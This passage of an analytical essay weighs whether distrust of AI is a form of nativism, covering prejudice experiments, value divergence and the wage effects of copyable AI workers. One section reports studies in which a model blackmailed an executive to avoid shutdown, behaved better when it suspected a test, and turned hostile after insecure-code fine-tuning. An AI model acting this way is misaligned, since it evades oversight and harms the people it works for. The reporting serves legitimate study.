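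The other experiments used simpler reminders of robots. In one, 323 people read an article that said either that robots were taking over human jobs or that automation was largely a myth. Those who read that robots were taking over jobs were slightly less prejudiced, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In another, 599 people rated immigrants, and people of another race, religion or sexual orientation, as possible doctors, politicians or spouses for their children. Those who also had to rate "an advanced humanoid robot" for these roles scored the humans about 8 points higher on a 100-point scale. In a similar experiment with 607 people and a different reminder, the gain was 5 points. But when 583 people wrote short essays about robots, their breakfast or something that had made them anxious, the topic made no overall difference to their prejudice.

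Across all the studies, the average effect was 0.26 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, then about 57 times in 100, a random person who had been thinking about robots would be less prejudiced than a random person who had not, where 50 would mean no effect. Jackson and colleagues think the reminders work by making people feel closer to humanity as a whole, since Christians and Muslims have a lot in common compared with robots. A simpler explanation for the 8 points may be that people who have just imagined a robot marrying their daughter find an immigrant son-in-law appealing by comparison, without feeling any closer to humanity.

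### Do the two papers conflict?

Studies conflict on whether worry about automation goes with hostility to immigrants. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz found that it does. But in a survey of 181 people, Jackson and colleagues found that those more anxious about robots tended to be less anxious about human outgroups (a correlation of −0.18) and to score lower on a measure of hostility to immigrants (−0.25).

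These correlations are weak, and the method may have helped to produce them. The negative link held when Jackson and colleagues controlled for conservatism, age and gender, but they had first subtracted each person's average from her answers, a common correction for people who give high numbers to everything. If one person rates her anxiety about robots at 6 and about each of four human groups at 5, while another rates all five at 2, the first is below her average on humans and the second is exactly at hers. The first therefore looks less afraid of foreigners than the second, even though her ratings were far higher. The seven larger surveys are better evidence about how the two worries are related in the population.

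The experiments are easier to reconcile. Gamez-Djokic and Waytz had people think about machines as a cause of layoffs, while Jackson and colleagues mostly had them think about robots as a kind of being. Jackson and colleagues suggest that people unite when they see robots as a distinct group, such as humanoids in a factory, but compete with one another when they see only an economic change, such as self-checkout tills. Their data from 37 countries show the opposite of their experiments. The countries that automated fastest over 42 years also grew more openly prejudiced, and rising unemployment explains part of this. Thinking briefly about robots may reduce prejudice even if losing jobs to them increases it.

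Other research supports the second half of that. *Misattributed blame* (2021) uses a national survey from the 2016 American election to show that workers whose jobs are at higher risk of automation are more likely to favour limits on immigration and oppose free trade. It argues that people blame foreigners rather than machines for losses that automation causes. IFOW's *Jobs at risk?*, a summary of work by Kaihovaara and Im, adds that the risk of automation affects attitudes to migration much more than the risk of jobs moving abroad.

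Neither 2020 paper seems to have been directly replicated, but newer studies address related questions. PsyPost's *As robots threaten our jobs and identity, people seek comfort* describes a study in which contact with highly capable robots reduced people's sense of mastery over their lives, which increased their wish for clear social rankings. That seems at odds with a growing sense of common humanity. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments in which people denied robots humanlike capabilities out of a preference for their own species. This is some of the best evidence that people judge machines unfairly, but underrating a robot's abilities would tend to make it less frightening.

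None of this tests Hanson's first premise directly, because the 2020 papers mostly measure how machines affect attitudes to people. The results of Jackson and colleagues do fit his claim that we side with those who are less different from us against those who are more different. But they suggest that the same instinct would make someone who is wary of AIs more welcoming to foreigners. And if people most distrusted whatever was most different from them, displaced workers should blame robots more than they blame Mexicans. Perhaps they don't because they see robots as tools rather than rivals.

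### What the surveys can tell us

The most direct test would be to ask the same people what they think of AI and of immigrants and check whether their answers correlate. Some recent surveys have covered both subjects. Pew Research Center's *Republican Party advantage on immigration narrows* (2026) reports a July survey that asked American adults which party they agreed with more on AI policy and on immigration policy. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a February and March survey in which 1,330 adults were asked many questions about AI and one about the handling of immigration. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* describes a poll that compared attitudes toward AI and ICE, the American agency that deports immigrants.

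However, there seems to be no published analysis of whether the individuals who are wary of AI are also wary of immigrants. The Annenberg tables break the answers down by groups such as party and age. The ICE comparison is between two averages, so it would be the same whether the people who disliked AI were ICE's critics or its supporters.

Polling by party hints, indirectly, that the two fears don't share a source. In an April 2026 poll reported in Fox News' *Meta's $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* (2026), 53% of Republicans and 57% of those who identify with Trump's MAGA movement viewed AI favourably, while 61% of Democrats viewed it unfavourably. The voters who most want to restrict immigration are among the friendliest to AI. Jackson and colleagues cite a similar observation by the historian Jill Lepore, that people tend to fear either immigrants or robots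 but seldom both. But the poll only compares groups. Among Republicans, the people most hostile to immigrants could also be the most hostile to AI, and only individual answers would show whether they are.

The party difference is also new. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reproduces a Pew finding that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in June 2025. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. Pew and Fox asked different questions, so the trend is uncertain. If it is real, instinct does not explain it, because instincts do not change within five years as political alliances do.

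*'AI Takeover… doesn't sound that bad!'* (Asbrock, Mayerl and colleagues, 2022) found an ambivalent relationship between authoritarianism and attitudes to AI in an online sample of 1,027 people in Germany. Authoritarians, who value obedience and convention, are usually more hostile to foreigners than other people are, so if the two fears had a common source, we would expect them to be more hostile to AI too.

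### Can a bad origin have a true object?

Even if Hanson is right about where the fear comes from, an inherited instinct can be a good guide in situations our ancestors never met. The fear of heights evolved long before skyscrapers and still helps keep window cleaners safe. It also leads some people to drive long distances when flying would be safer. Whether to trust an instinct in a new situation depends on whether the situation poses the kind of danger the instinct evolved to protect us from.

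Hanson thinks distrust of strangers is out of date because trade and law now keep the peace. By that reasoning, it is out of date for AIs only if trade and law would restrain them too, and Hanson and his critics disagree about whether they would. Anyone who calls the distrust of AIs outdated must first show that they would, and once that is shown, tracing the distrust to an old instinct adds little to the case against it.

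The argument also applies only to people whose fear comes from the instinct. Surveys of the public may well find a good deal of unease about metal minds, but Hanson's main opponents are writers who give reasons. Grace, for example, argues that AIs could agree among themselves to rob humans, and her argument would be just as good or bad if she had arrived at it calmly.

### Why some people welcome AI

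Debunking works equally well against people who welcome AIs. AI companies profit when customers trust their products and governments leave them alone, and they can pay for a lot of persuasion. Users grow fond of chatbots that are always patient and interested in them. Rózsa et al. (2025) study people who think well of AI but use it in problematic ways, and who may not be the best judges of what AIs are like. The tendency to see a friend in anything that talks like one is probably as old as the fear of strangers, and a program that learned to talk from human writing will trigger that tendency whether or not it means well.

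One could argue, in parallel with Hanson, that people welcome AIs because of these influences, which would work even if AIs were dangerous, so the welcome is poor evidence that AIs are safe. This argument has the same limits as his. Assadi's company sells to AI labs, which is a reason to check his argument about property carefully, but he may still be right.

### What would show prejudice

Researchers can look for prejudice by varying the evidence about a group and seeing whether people's judgement of it changes. A researcher could describe a town's accounting firm, with the same five years of clean audits, to three groups of people, telling one that the staff are locals, another that they are immigrants and the third that they are AIs. She could then tell half of each group about a scandal at the firm. It would suggest prejudice if the clean audits reassured people less about the AIs than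 about the locals and the scandal alarmed them more.

If people stayed just as afraid of an AI after learning that it had a record of obeying the law, that wouldn't prove their fear came from the same source as fear of foreigners, because the same record can justify less confidence in an AI than in an immigrant. An owner may replace the program overnight with one that has no record, and an AI might behave well only while auditors are watching. The researcher would have to tell people that the program had not changed and that the audits came without warning. Anyone who was still just as afraid would need to give another reason for the fear.

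Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) reports that the political scientist Baobao Zhang told people in three studies that automation threatened American jobs far more than immigration or trade did, but their views on immigration and trade did not change. That looks like prejudice if jobs were their reason for those views, though some of them may have had other reasons that her information did not address. By contrast, *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) found that workers' views of automation did change. In its survey of more than 9,000 workers in nine countries, more reported potential benefits from robots and AI than potential costs, and the prospect of financial incentives improved their views of automation further, so at least some of their unease was evidently about who would gain.

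People can also refuse to change their minds without being prejudiced. A resident who keeps her human accountant out of partiality, while admitting that the AI is honest and better at sums, has no mistaken belief about the AI for an audit to correct. There is more reason to suspect prejudice in a neighbour who says he is worried about fraud, asks for audits, gets them, and then finds something else to worry about each year.

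## Do AI values differ more than immigrants' values do?

A resident who has read five years of clean audits may accept that the AI accounting firm is honest and still worry about how it will spend its money. An immigrant accountant who prospered would probably buy a bigger house, send her children to university and perhaps sponsor the football team. An AI might want something that nobody in the town would think worth having. This worry about value divergence, meaning how far an agent's aims differ from those of present humans, is an objection to the charge of nativism.

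1. Those who gain wealth or power within the law use it to pursue their own aims, and so shape the world that others live in.
2. Immigrants' aims are close to natives' aims, because both have human bodies, needs and feelings, and their children's aims are usually closer still.
3. The aims of AIs come from training, and nothing guarantees that they will be close to human aims or move closer.
4. So a person can have a reason to resist the rise of law-abiding AIs that gives her no reason to resist immigrants.

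The third step is only that AIs could vary far more than people do, not that every AI will have strange aims. A reader of Overcoming Bias complained that Hanson puts humans and AIs at two ends of a single line between "us" and "them". Hanson's opponents think developers are picking minds from a space with a great many dimensions, and that human differences cover very little of it.

Hanson would call the first step unimportant, since he holds that law and trade can work between creatures that aren't human. But aims can matter a lot even when everybody obeys the law. Suppose a retired couple and an AI each own $1 million and earn 5% a year after inflation. The couple and their heirs spend 3% of their wealth each year, while the AI spends nothing because it only wants to own more. After 50 years the family has about $2.7 million and the AI has about $11.5 million. Some people hoard money too,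 but they die, and their heirs usually enjoy spending it. In a talk about a world that no longer needs human labour, Carlsmith raised the more general fear that good values, such as a love of beauty, may lose out in the long run to "locust-like" values that maximise growth for its own sake.

### What immigrants bring with them

Thomas Jefferson doubted that immigrants' aims were close enough to Americans', and feared that they would bring "the principles of the governments they leave". The economist Benjamin Powell quotes the passage in *Would Immigrants Destroy our Freedoms?*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute.

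*Culture: Persistence and Evolution* (Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli, 2014) measured how quickly the attitudes of European immigrants' descendants approached the American norm. Attitudes to cooperation, redistribution and children's independence converged fairly quickly, but political orientation and deep religious beliefs converged very slowly. The study followed families beyond the second generation, where most earlier work had stopped, and found less persistence than that work had suggested. So the second step is true of many attitudes, but convergence may take longer than the lifetimes of people who now object to their immigrant neighbours.

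The economist Garett Jones thinks newcomers can make a country worse without breaking any of its laws. In a November 2019 post on Econlib, Bryan Caplan describes his dispute with Jones over an extreme case in which everyone on Earth moves to the United States. Under Jones's assumptions, world output would rise 81%, but the average income of present Americans would fall from $58,000 to $33,000. The calculation relies on the claim that a nation's average IQ largely determines how productive it is. Many researchers reject the national IQ figures, which for poor countries often come from small, unrepresentative samples.

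Caplan argues that Americans would not lose much even if Jones were right about IQ, because skilled workers would be scarcer in the new population and could charge more, and immigrants' children would partly catch up. He adds that Jones's model implies that open borders with China, Japan and Europe would be good policy, though Jones is known as an immigration sceptic. In *The Culture Transplant* (2022), Jones also makes a case that depends more directly on values. He argues that migrants bring attitudes to trust, saving and government, and that these attitudes last for generations and change the places where migrants settle.

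Powell and his colleagues looked for such damage in an index of economic freedom, which scores countries on the size of government, property rights, sound money, foreign trade and regulation. They studied 110 countries between 1990 and 2011 and ran 32 versions of the analysis. None showed a statistically significant link between immigration and less economic freedom, and half showed a significant link with more. The positive link could exist because countries that become freer and richer attract more immigrants. Powell used the number of immigrants already present in 1990 to reduce this problem, but he admits this does not eliminate it.

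Two sudden migrations provide a better test. In the 1990s immigrants from the Soviet Union, who could vote on arrival, increased Israel's population by 20%. If immigrants brought their home country's institutions with them, Israel should have become less free. Instead its economic freedom score rose by 45%, and it climbed from 92nd place in the world to 54th. Jordan took in Palestinians displaced by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, equal to about 10% of its population, and rose from 65th to 42nd. Both countries also improved more than a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble them before the migration. However, Israel's immigrants had a claim to a Jewish state and many of Jordan's had ties to people there, so Powell doubts how far the results apply elsewhere.

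The two sudden migrations added at most a fifth to a country's population, while in Jones's imagined case present Americans would make up about 4% of the US population. Immigrants were a much larger share of some countries in Powell's larger study, up to 77% in Kuwait, but those countries' governments had chosen whom to admit. So Powell and Jones could both be right. Powell also says that mixed populations in American history found it harder to organise unions and were less willing to pay for welfare. He counts this in favour of immigration because it protected economic freedom, but a trade unionist could see it as a change for the worse. Still, none of these writers doubts that the newcomers wanted wages, safety and a future for their children.

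### What language models seem to value

Some people doubt that today's AIs have any values to compare with ours. Another reader of Hanson's blog asked whether "grey goo", an imaginary swarm of tiny machines that turn everything into copies of themselves, values growth and competition. He thought it only replicates, and that a future of automated factories building driverless cars for nobody would be a loss in the same way.

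At least in how they talk, language models express familiar human values, unlike grey goo. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) examined about 308,000 conversations with Claude, a model made by the researchers' employer, Anthropic. These were the conversations, out of a sample of 700,000, in which Claude had to do more than supply facts. The values it expressed most often included helpfulness, professionalism and transparency. It strongly supported the user's own values in 28% of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3%. People in the town would be happy to employ a person who behaved this way. But Anthropic trained Claude to be a good assistant, and its behavior in that role is weak evidence of what it would do with a fortune.

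Hanson claimed in Quillette that the companies that make AIs and their customers roughly choose AI values. One reader replied that this is impossible with current technology. Another thought ChatGPT's makers had clearly chosen its values, because the raw model behaved much worse before they trained it to be agreeable.

Developers do not choose all of a model's values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and found that larger models chose more consistently. They calculated from these choices that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. No customer asked for that preference, and it may not be a settled value. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural values a model appears to hold change considerably with the format of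 the question. People's survey answers also shift with the wording, though rarely as much.

Models do not always act on what they say about ethics. In a 2025 experiment called *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic gave models control of email accounts at fictional companies. In one scenario, a model learned that an executive was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and several models wrote that blackmail was unethical before attempting it. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other ways out, and they knew of no such case in real use. They also found that Claude blackmailed in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation seemed real, but in only about 7% of those in which it wrote that it was probably a test. Anyone inferring an AI's values from its conduct therefore has to allow for the possibility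 that it may act differently when it thinks it is being tested.

Training can also change a model's aims in ways nobody intended. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. Learning careless work habits on a job does not change an immigrant's views on unrelated moral questions such as slavery.

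Companies have since replaced all these models. The intrusions of 2026 suggest that newer agents still sometimes do what their developers forbid, but a break-in is weak evidence of what an agent values in the long run. Language models express recognisably human values, as expected of systems that learned from human writing. The third step of the objection is therefore weaker for them than for the alien minds that philosophers imagine. It still has some force, because the models' aims seem easier to change by accident than a person's, and harder to discover.

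### Would strange aims matter?

Matthew Barnett, who wants AIs to have legal rights, thinks even unaligned AIs will probably be conscious and share our social and moral concepts. He sees little reason to think they deserve life and liberty less than we do. He would let them have some control over the future, as he would let human children, although neither may share his exact values. He also strongly disagrees with the values of many living people, but does not think this entitles him to take away their rights.

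An AI could share all our moral concepts without wanting anything that we want, just as a successful con man has to understand what his victims will take for honesty but does not care about being honest. Barnett, who says he has little faith in the natural kindness of humans, could answer that people do not care much about strangers either. A contributor to *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, a discussion on LessWrong, suggests that human kindness arose partly by accident. For example, our ancestors used empathy to predict what others would do, and a mind that predicts people in some other way might never develop empathy.

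Barnett compares the arrival of AIs to ordinary population growth. In a comment on Carlsmith's *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), he supposes for the sake of argument that people's ultimate values differ, as the essay suggests they may. Every new person then brings different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. But few of us would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, because more people means more inventions and more trade. Barnett thinks the same may be true of AIs, and doubts that 8 billion humans would do better alone than alongside 72 billion AIs of human ability. He makes exceptions for AIs that are warlike, that stay outside our culture or that naturally form a coalition against us. He would also favour slowing down if he thought human extinction more than 90% likely.

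This is a good argument against the view that adding agents with different aims must make us worse off. Another participant replied that ordinary people share important aims, since almost nobody wants to remove the oxygen from the atmosphere, and that they care about one another. He said the 1% or so who treat everyone as a means to an end do a great deal of damage, and he shuddered to think of a world in which 90% of people were like that. Barnett answered that a baker sells bread out of self-interest, and that even a sociopath usually does better by keeping his promises, because others will find out if he breaks them.

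Barnett is probably right about the bread, but the oxygen is a harder case for him. Clean air is easy to protect now because everyone who might own a factory also has to breathe. Machines don't breathe, and oxygen rusts metal. An AI firm could obey every air-quality rule while lobbying for weaker ones, and it would lack the personal interest in clean air that restrains even the most selfish human owner.

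Barnett is also judging from the point of view of his own life. He would rather live in an America with the values of the 1950s and four times today's income than in the America of the 2020s, and he doesn't care much about living on through descendants. His disagreement with another commenter is more about what to hope for than about AIs. That commenter, who was thinking about the very long run, would accept slower growth now in exchange for a larger share of the future for people with values like his.

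### Are humans any less strange?

Hanson replies that human values vary enormously too. He returns to the theme in conversations that Frank Lantz paraphrases in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. Lantz designed *Universal Paperclips*, a game in which the player is an AI that turns the universe into paperclips.

Katja Grace suggests to Hanson that only our means change much, while core aims such as happiness stay the same. Hanson replies that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do. Grace gives the example of AIs that want only profit, and Hanson says that people already want profit. When she answers that people want it for the sake of other things, such as being liked, he asks how she knows. He argues that we can't tell whether we want friends in order to succeed or success in order to have friends, so we can't say that an AI wants things for the wrong reasons.

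His point is good, but it proves less than he needs. Grace isn't sure what she fundamentally cares about, but she says she would not like a world in which nothing happens except a number in a ledger getting bigger. This seems reasonable, since people can tell that a dial tone is not a good song even if they cannot define music.

In Lantz's retelling, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says he would be mostly content if a civilisation with the values of China in 2000 BC, or of most other past human societies, spread across the galaxy. But he would be very upset if his grandchildren turned out as different from him as he expects AIs to be. Hanson tells him that he is holding AIs to a much higher standard of conformity than his own descendants, and Mowshowitz agrees and thinks this is right. Hanson had complained that people on Twitter could say little about why they trusted humans more, but Mowshowitz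 has a reason, which is that most of the human societies he knows of seem tolerable to him and he has no such record for AIs.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks the number of conceivable values matters less than the values of the AIs we are likely to build, which learn from everything we have written. He also finds it hard to imagine a mind clever enough to take over the world but uninteresting. He suspects Plato would find our world ordinary after living in it for a decade. Hanson concedes that many people would say this is because Plato was human, and that minds from further away might never settle down among us. But he thinks AIs will start out on the same path as us. The language models of 2025 support his claim about where AIs start, but no one knows how far they would drift once they no longer needed to please customers.

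### How much can a small difference matter?

Some writers think aims close to human ones might not be close enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls human value "fragile", and Carlsmith takes these examples from him: removing the capacity for boredom from our values could produce a future that replays one perfect experience forever, and removing our wish for contact with reality could produce a world of people dreaming inside machines.

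The usual argument for fragility is that two sets of values can agree on every familiar choice and still disagree about extreme ones. Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison to the trains around San Francisco. Between Balboa Park and West Oakland, it doesn't matter which line you take, but further on the Red Line goes to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the map. Similarly, someone who wants to maximise pleasure and someone who wants only to minimise suffering would both give money to a children's hospital. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer it empty.

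Fragility does not apply when an AI's values are close to yours in every possible world. Suppose you and an AI each score every world out of 100, and your scores never differ by more than 5 points. If you give your favourite world 100, the AI gives it at least 95. The AI therefore gives its own favourite at least 95, and you give that world at least 90. So if the AI chooses, you lose at most 10 points. Its choice can be a disaster only if your scores differ widely for some worlds, usually ones unlike any the AI met in training.

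Nobody knows how often this would happen. Carlsmith quotes Grace's remark that human faces could be called fragile too, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a face. Yet programs that learn to draw faces almost never leave out the nose. This is an encouraging sign for AIs that learn values from examples, although such programs were also known for drawing people with six fingers.

Carlsmith worries that the argument applies to humans too. Some of his friends would accept the dreaming machines that Yudkowsky considers worthless. If small differences in values are fatal, then most people are "paperclippers" to one another, and anyone who follows the argument to the end can trust only her present self, since reading a book might change her. Carlsmith doesn't believe this. He thinks a great many humans would make a far better world than one full of paperclips. But he says it is convenient,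 and so far undefended, to claim that people would agree if they thought long enough.

Carlsmith concludes that much of the trouble comes from imagining one agent with complete power. We don't know what our neighbours would do as dictators of the universe, and we live together with "a heavy dose of not having to find out". *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, a formal treatment of the problem, likewise defines catastrophe by what happens as an agent's power to optimise keeps increasing. An accounting firm that faces competition, rent and taxes has nothing like unlimited power. So fragility is a poor reason to shut down one firm with slightly odd aims, but a much better reason to prevent AIs from collectively owning almost everything. Having many AIs instead of one would not by itself remove the worry. Carlsmith imagines a world shared by AIs that love staples and AIs that love thumbtacks,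 and says that good values need some power of their own to protect them.

### Four law-abiding newcomers

It is hard to tell whether people resist AIs because of the AIs' values or simply because they are AIs. In *AI Risk Convo Synthesis*, Hanson says that people who favor natives over foreigners tend to think worse of foreigners and see them as all alike, and that people who favor humans do the same with AIs. Their various beliefs about AIs go together, which he thinks would be puzzling unless partiality lay behind them. But the beliefs would also go together if one led to the others. Someone who starts from the view that AI values could be very strange will naturally expect AIs to be more deceptive and more likely to revolt.

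A better test is to change one thing at a time. Suppose four newcomers to the town all obey the law, pay their taxes and earn the same profits.

| | Familiar aims | Remote aims |
|---|---|---|
| **Human** | An accountant from abroad who wants a house, friends and good schools for her children | A sect that wants to cover all the land it can buy with identical concrete spheres |
| **AI** | An AI that enjoys the company of its neighbours and pays for the library | An AI that wants to cover all the land it can buy with identical concrete spheres |

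A resident who accepts the human accountant and the library-loving AI but resists the human and the AI who make spheres cares about values. A resident who accepts both humans but resists both AIs cares about species. Someone who resists all four may simply dislike newcomers, or may be an accountant worried about her income. Hanson would presumably welcome all four.

Most people's answers will be less tidy, and numbers help describe them. Suppose a resident rates her opposition from 0 to 10 and gives the foreign accountant 1, the sect 4, the friendly AI 3 and the AI with the spheres 9. Remote aims add 3 points for humans and 6 for AIs. Being an AI adds 2 points when the aims are familiar and 5 when they are remote. She cares about both values and species, but the same aim of making spheres raises her opposition twice as much when an AI has it.

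She might have a good reason for this. The sect's children may grow up with other interests and give up the spheres, and the AI has no such children. We could test whether this is her reason by telling her that the sect has kept the same aims for 300 years and will continue to. If her rating of the sect then rises to 9, she was worried about assimilation. If it stays at 4, she seems to favor humans somewhat just for being human.

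She may also doubt that the AI is friendly. The blackmail experiment gives her some reason to suspect that it is only pretending to like its neighbours. We should therefore ask her about both an AI that seems friendly and one that she knows for certain is friendly. Only her second answer would show whether she minds that it is an AI.

Some people in this debate have more or less given their answers already. Mowshowitz's remark about ancient China suggests that he cares about values. One of Hanson's readers, speaking for the "human-essentialist," says it would be as grave a failure if his descendants copied their minds into computers and then killed themselves as if they became paperclips. The copies would have familiar aims, so he cares mostly about biology. Another reader asked people to imagine that their children had all converted to Islam and were happy and prosperous. He would be fine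 with that, but he thinks one of his relatives would be horrified. The relative might be just as alarmed by the AI with the spheres, but that alarm alone wouldn't show that he was judging the AI fairly.

### Does the objection prove too much?

The sect is a problem for anyone who resists AIs because of their values. If aims far from our own are reason enough to keep out an AI, they seem to be reason enough to keep out people who have them.

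Governments have excluded people for their values. In 1901 Leon Czolgosz, an anarchist born in Michigan, shot President McKinley, and two years later Congress barred foreign anarchists from the country. Under that law the government ordered the deportation of John Turner, an English trade unionist who had come to give lectures, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 1904. Today most people would call that unjust. People who worry about the values of AIs need to explain why they are not making the same mistake, and they could give several answers.

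They could say that divergence in values counts only beyond a threshold, which humans almost never reach. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay disputed this, saying that most people's deepest wishes were worth no more to him than paperclips. His example was a British lottery winner who had reportedly spent £9.7 million on parties and cocaine. Someone looked the man up and replied that he had also given £1 million each to his mother, aunt and sister, so even his life showed values that most of us recognise. Turner's politics were nowhere near the threshold, since he wanted better lives for working people.

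The threshold still needs a justification, and setting it wherever the range of human values happens to end would be speciesism in disguise. One possible justification is the power a newcomer could gain. A sect that owns one field of spheres does little harm, but if it owned the whole county, its neighbours would have nowhere to live. If power is the concern, the town does not need to examine anyone's aims. The law professor Ilya Somin, replying to Powell, recommends what he calls keyhole solutions, which address a particular harm from immigration without keeping immigrants out. Here the town could limit how much land anyone may cover with concrete. That limit would not be nativist, because it would apply equally to the sect, the AI and a local builder.

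A different answer appeals to individual rights. The members of the sect need somewhere to live and work, and a country that turns them away may ruin their lives, so their claims can outweigh a reasonable dislike of their aims. If an AI has no interests, it has no such claim. This is the simplest way to treat the two groups of sphere-makers differently without prejudice, but it works only if the AI lacks moral status. If the AI can suffer, its right to a livelihood has to be weighed as well, and people who say that having remote values forfeits such rights would have to say the same about the sect.

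Carlsmith's next essay warns that thinking about AI risk tends towards calling more and more agents, including humans, "misaligned", meaning that we could not trust them to optimise the universe according to their own values. Almost nobody would pass that test, and we do not normally require people to pass it before they open a shop. If an AI fails it, that shows only that we should not give it control of the universe.

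Finally, they could ask for evidence about the individual. The case against Turner was that he belonged to a class of people Congress thought dangerous, and nobody showed that he had hurt anyone or planned to. Residents who resist the accounting firm because "AIs" want strange things are reasoning the same way, unless they know something about this AI. They may know very little about a new model, and then the wide range of possible AIs is a fair reason to ask for more evidence before trusting it. An auditor can test an AI more thoroughly than a border officer can test a migrant, by putting the same AI through ten thousand situations, but the AI may notice the test, which makes evidence harder to get. If the auditors overcame this and found that the AI's aims were ordinary, a resident who still gave its aims as his reason for keeping it out would be treating it much as Congress treated Turner.

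## Copying, wages and who owns the machines

The eight accountants who lost their practices may not care what the AI wants. Even if they accept that it is honest and will spend its profits on the library, they still have no income. Opponents of immigration have made the same complaint about foreign workers for generations. Economists have a good answer to it, but that answer relies on facts about immigrants that may not be true of a worker that anyone can copy.

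### Why immigrants rarely lower wages

*The Economics of Migration* (Portes, 2019) acknowledges that immigrants compete for jobs. But they also spend what they earn, which creates work for other people. Economists call the belief that there is a fixed number of jobs the "lump of labour fallacy". Portes adds that letting a foreigner come and work is formally identical to removing a barrier to trade with her country. Both let people specialise in what they do comparatively well and raise average income, although those who compete directly with the newcomers may lose, at least in the short run.

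Investment also helps wages recover. Suppose capital, meaning machines and buildings, earns one third of a country's income, and the number of workers suddenly rises by 10%. Each worker now has less capital to work with. In the standard textbook model, wages vary with the cube root of capital per worker, so they fall by about 3.1%. But capital earns its owners about 6.6% more, because more people want to use it. That attracts investment until capital per worker and wages return to their original levels.

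The most famous test came in Miami, where a 1980 boatlift from the Cuban port of Mariel increased the labour force by 7%. In the textbook model, an increase of that size would lower wages by about 2% at first. David Card's *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* found virtually no effect on the wages of non-Cuban workers between 1979 and 1985, and no sign of higher unemployment among the less skilled.

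The Harvard economist George Borjas disagrees. In *Still More on Mariel*, he concluded that wages fell by 10 to 30% for high school dropouts, who competed most directly with the Cubans. The two sides have argued about who counts as a dropout, and Borjas (2016), in *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, complained that a rival study had included 16- to 18-year-olds who were still at school. But the Cato Institute points out that a later paper by Borjas and Joan Monras found that the boatlift raised the wages of workers who had finished high school. Borjas also finds that low-skilled wages in Miami had fully recovered by 1990. We would expect this if capital caught up, though workers leaving the city could have had the same effect.

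The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, reviewed the research in *The Economic and Fiscal Consequences of Immigration* (2017) and found that immigration has very little long-term effect on native workers' wages and employment overall. Any losses fall mainly on earlier immigrants and native high school dropouts. The review also explains why some natives gain. If foreign builders arrive and builders' wages fall, firms hire more builders and then need more supervisors.

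Newer estimates are more favourable. Caiumi and Peri (2025), in *Immigration's Effect on US Wages and Employment Redux*, estimate that immigration between 2000 and 2023 raised the wages of Americans without a college degree by 2.6 to 3.4%. They also find that natives moved into better occupations because immigrants took on different tasks. Much of the older disagreement was about how easily immigrants can replace native workers. According to de Brauw, in *Does immigration reduce wages*, Borjas had assumed that immigrants and natives with the same schooling and experience were perfect substitutes. In practice they often differ, for instance in how well they speak English. A study that dropped the assumption found that immigration raised wages.

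Keeping immigrants out doesn't reliably help the workers it is meant to help either. In 1965 the United States ended the bracero programme, which brought in seasonal farm workers from Mexico. Portes says the aim was to raise American farm workers' pay. Instead, farmers switched crops or bought machines, and employed fewer people.

### What copying changes

An immigrant's family and country spent about twenty years raising and training her, and an employer can't copy her. AI doesn't have this limit because of its copyability, the ability to produce another worker with the same skills and aims for the cost of running it. If AI copies multiplied a country's effective labour by ten while its capital stayed the same, wages would fall by about 54% under the cube-root rule.

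Wages would recover if capital then grew tenfold, but investors can now turn capital into workers. An investor with a million dollars used to build an office and hope to find people to fill it. Now she can also buy chips and run more AI accountants. Whenever new offices start to push wages up, running another copy becomes profitable, so the number of workers rises again and capital per worker never recovers.

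In that case, the cost of running a copy limits what a human can earn. Suppose a copy costs $2 an hour to run in total and does four times as much work in an hour as a human accountant. An employer can then buy an hour's worth of her work for $0.50, so nobody will pay her more than that for any job the copy can do. If chips improve and the copy costs $1 an hour, her limit drops to $0.25. Her wages might go further because everything AIs produce would be cheaper, but food and housing might not fall in price as much because they also need land.

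Copying weakens the other parts of the answer too. When foreign builders arrive, native supervisors gain because they are scarce, but if AI builders made supervisors scarce, somebody would copy an AI supervisor. A native who speaks better English than an immigrant can move to a job dealing with customers, but an AI already speaks good English. The AI firm's earnings still create demand, whether its owner spends them on yachts or electricity, but more demand for yachts raises human wages only if people build the yachts or do other work that copies can't do more cheaply.

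All this assumes that copies can closely substitute for people in most work. They cannot yet, and how soon they might is disputable. Economists who model advanced AI mostly start by assuming that it can do everything people do, then ask what could still keep wages up.

### When chips have better things to do

The $2 in the example is a market price, and it could rise. If the same chips could earn $120 an hour looking for new drugs, nobody would rent them out for $2 to do bookkeeping, and the ceiling on the accountant's wage would be $30. She would keep her job because of comparative advantage, which is also why Salib and Goldstein's tax lawyer pays a slower accountant. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, relate this to the idea that a mind as far above us as we are above ants might still have a use for us.

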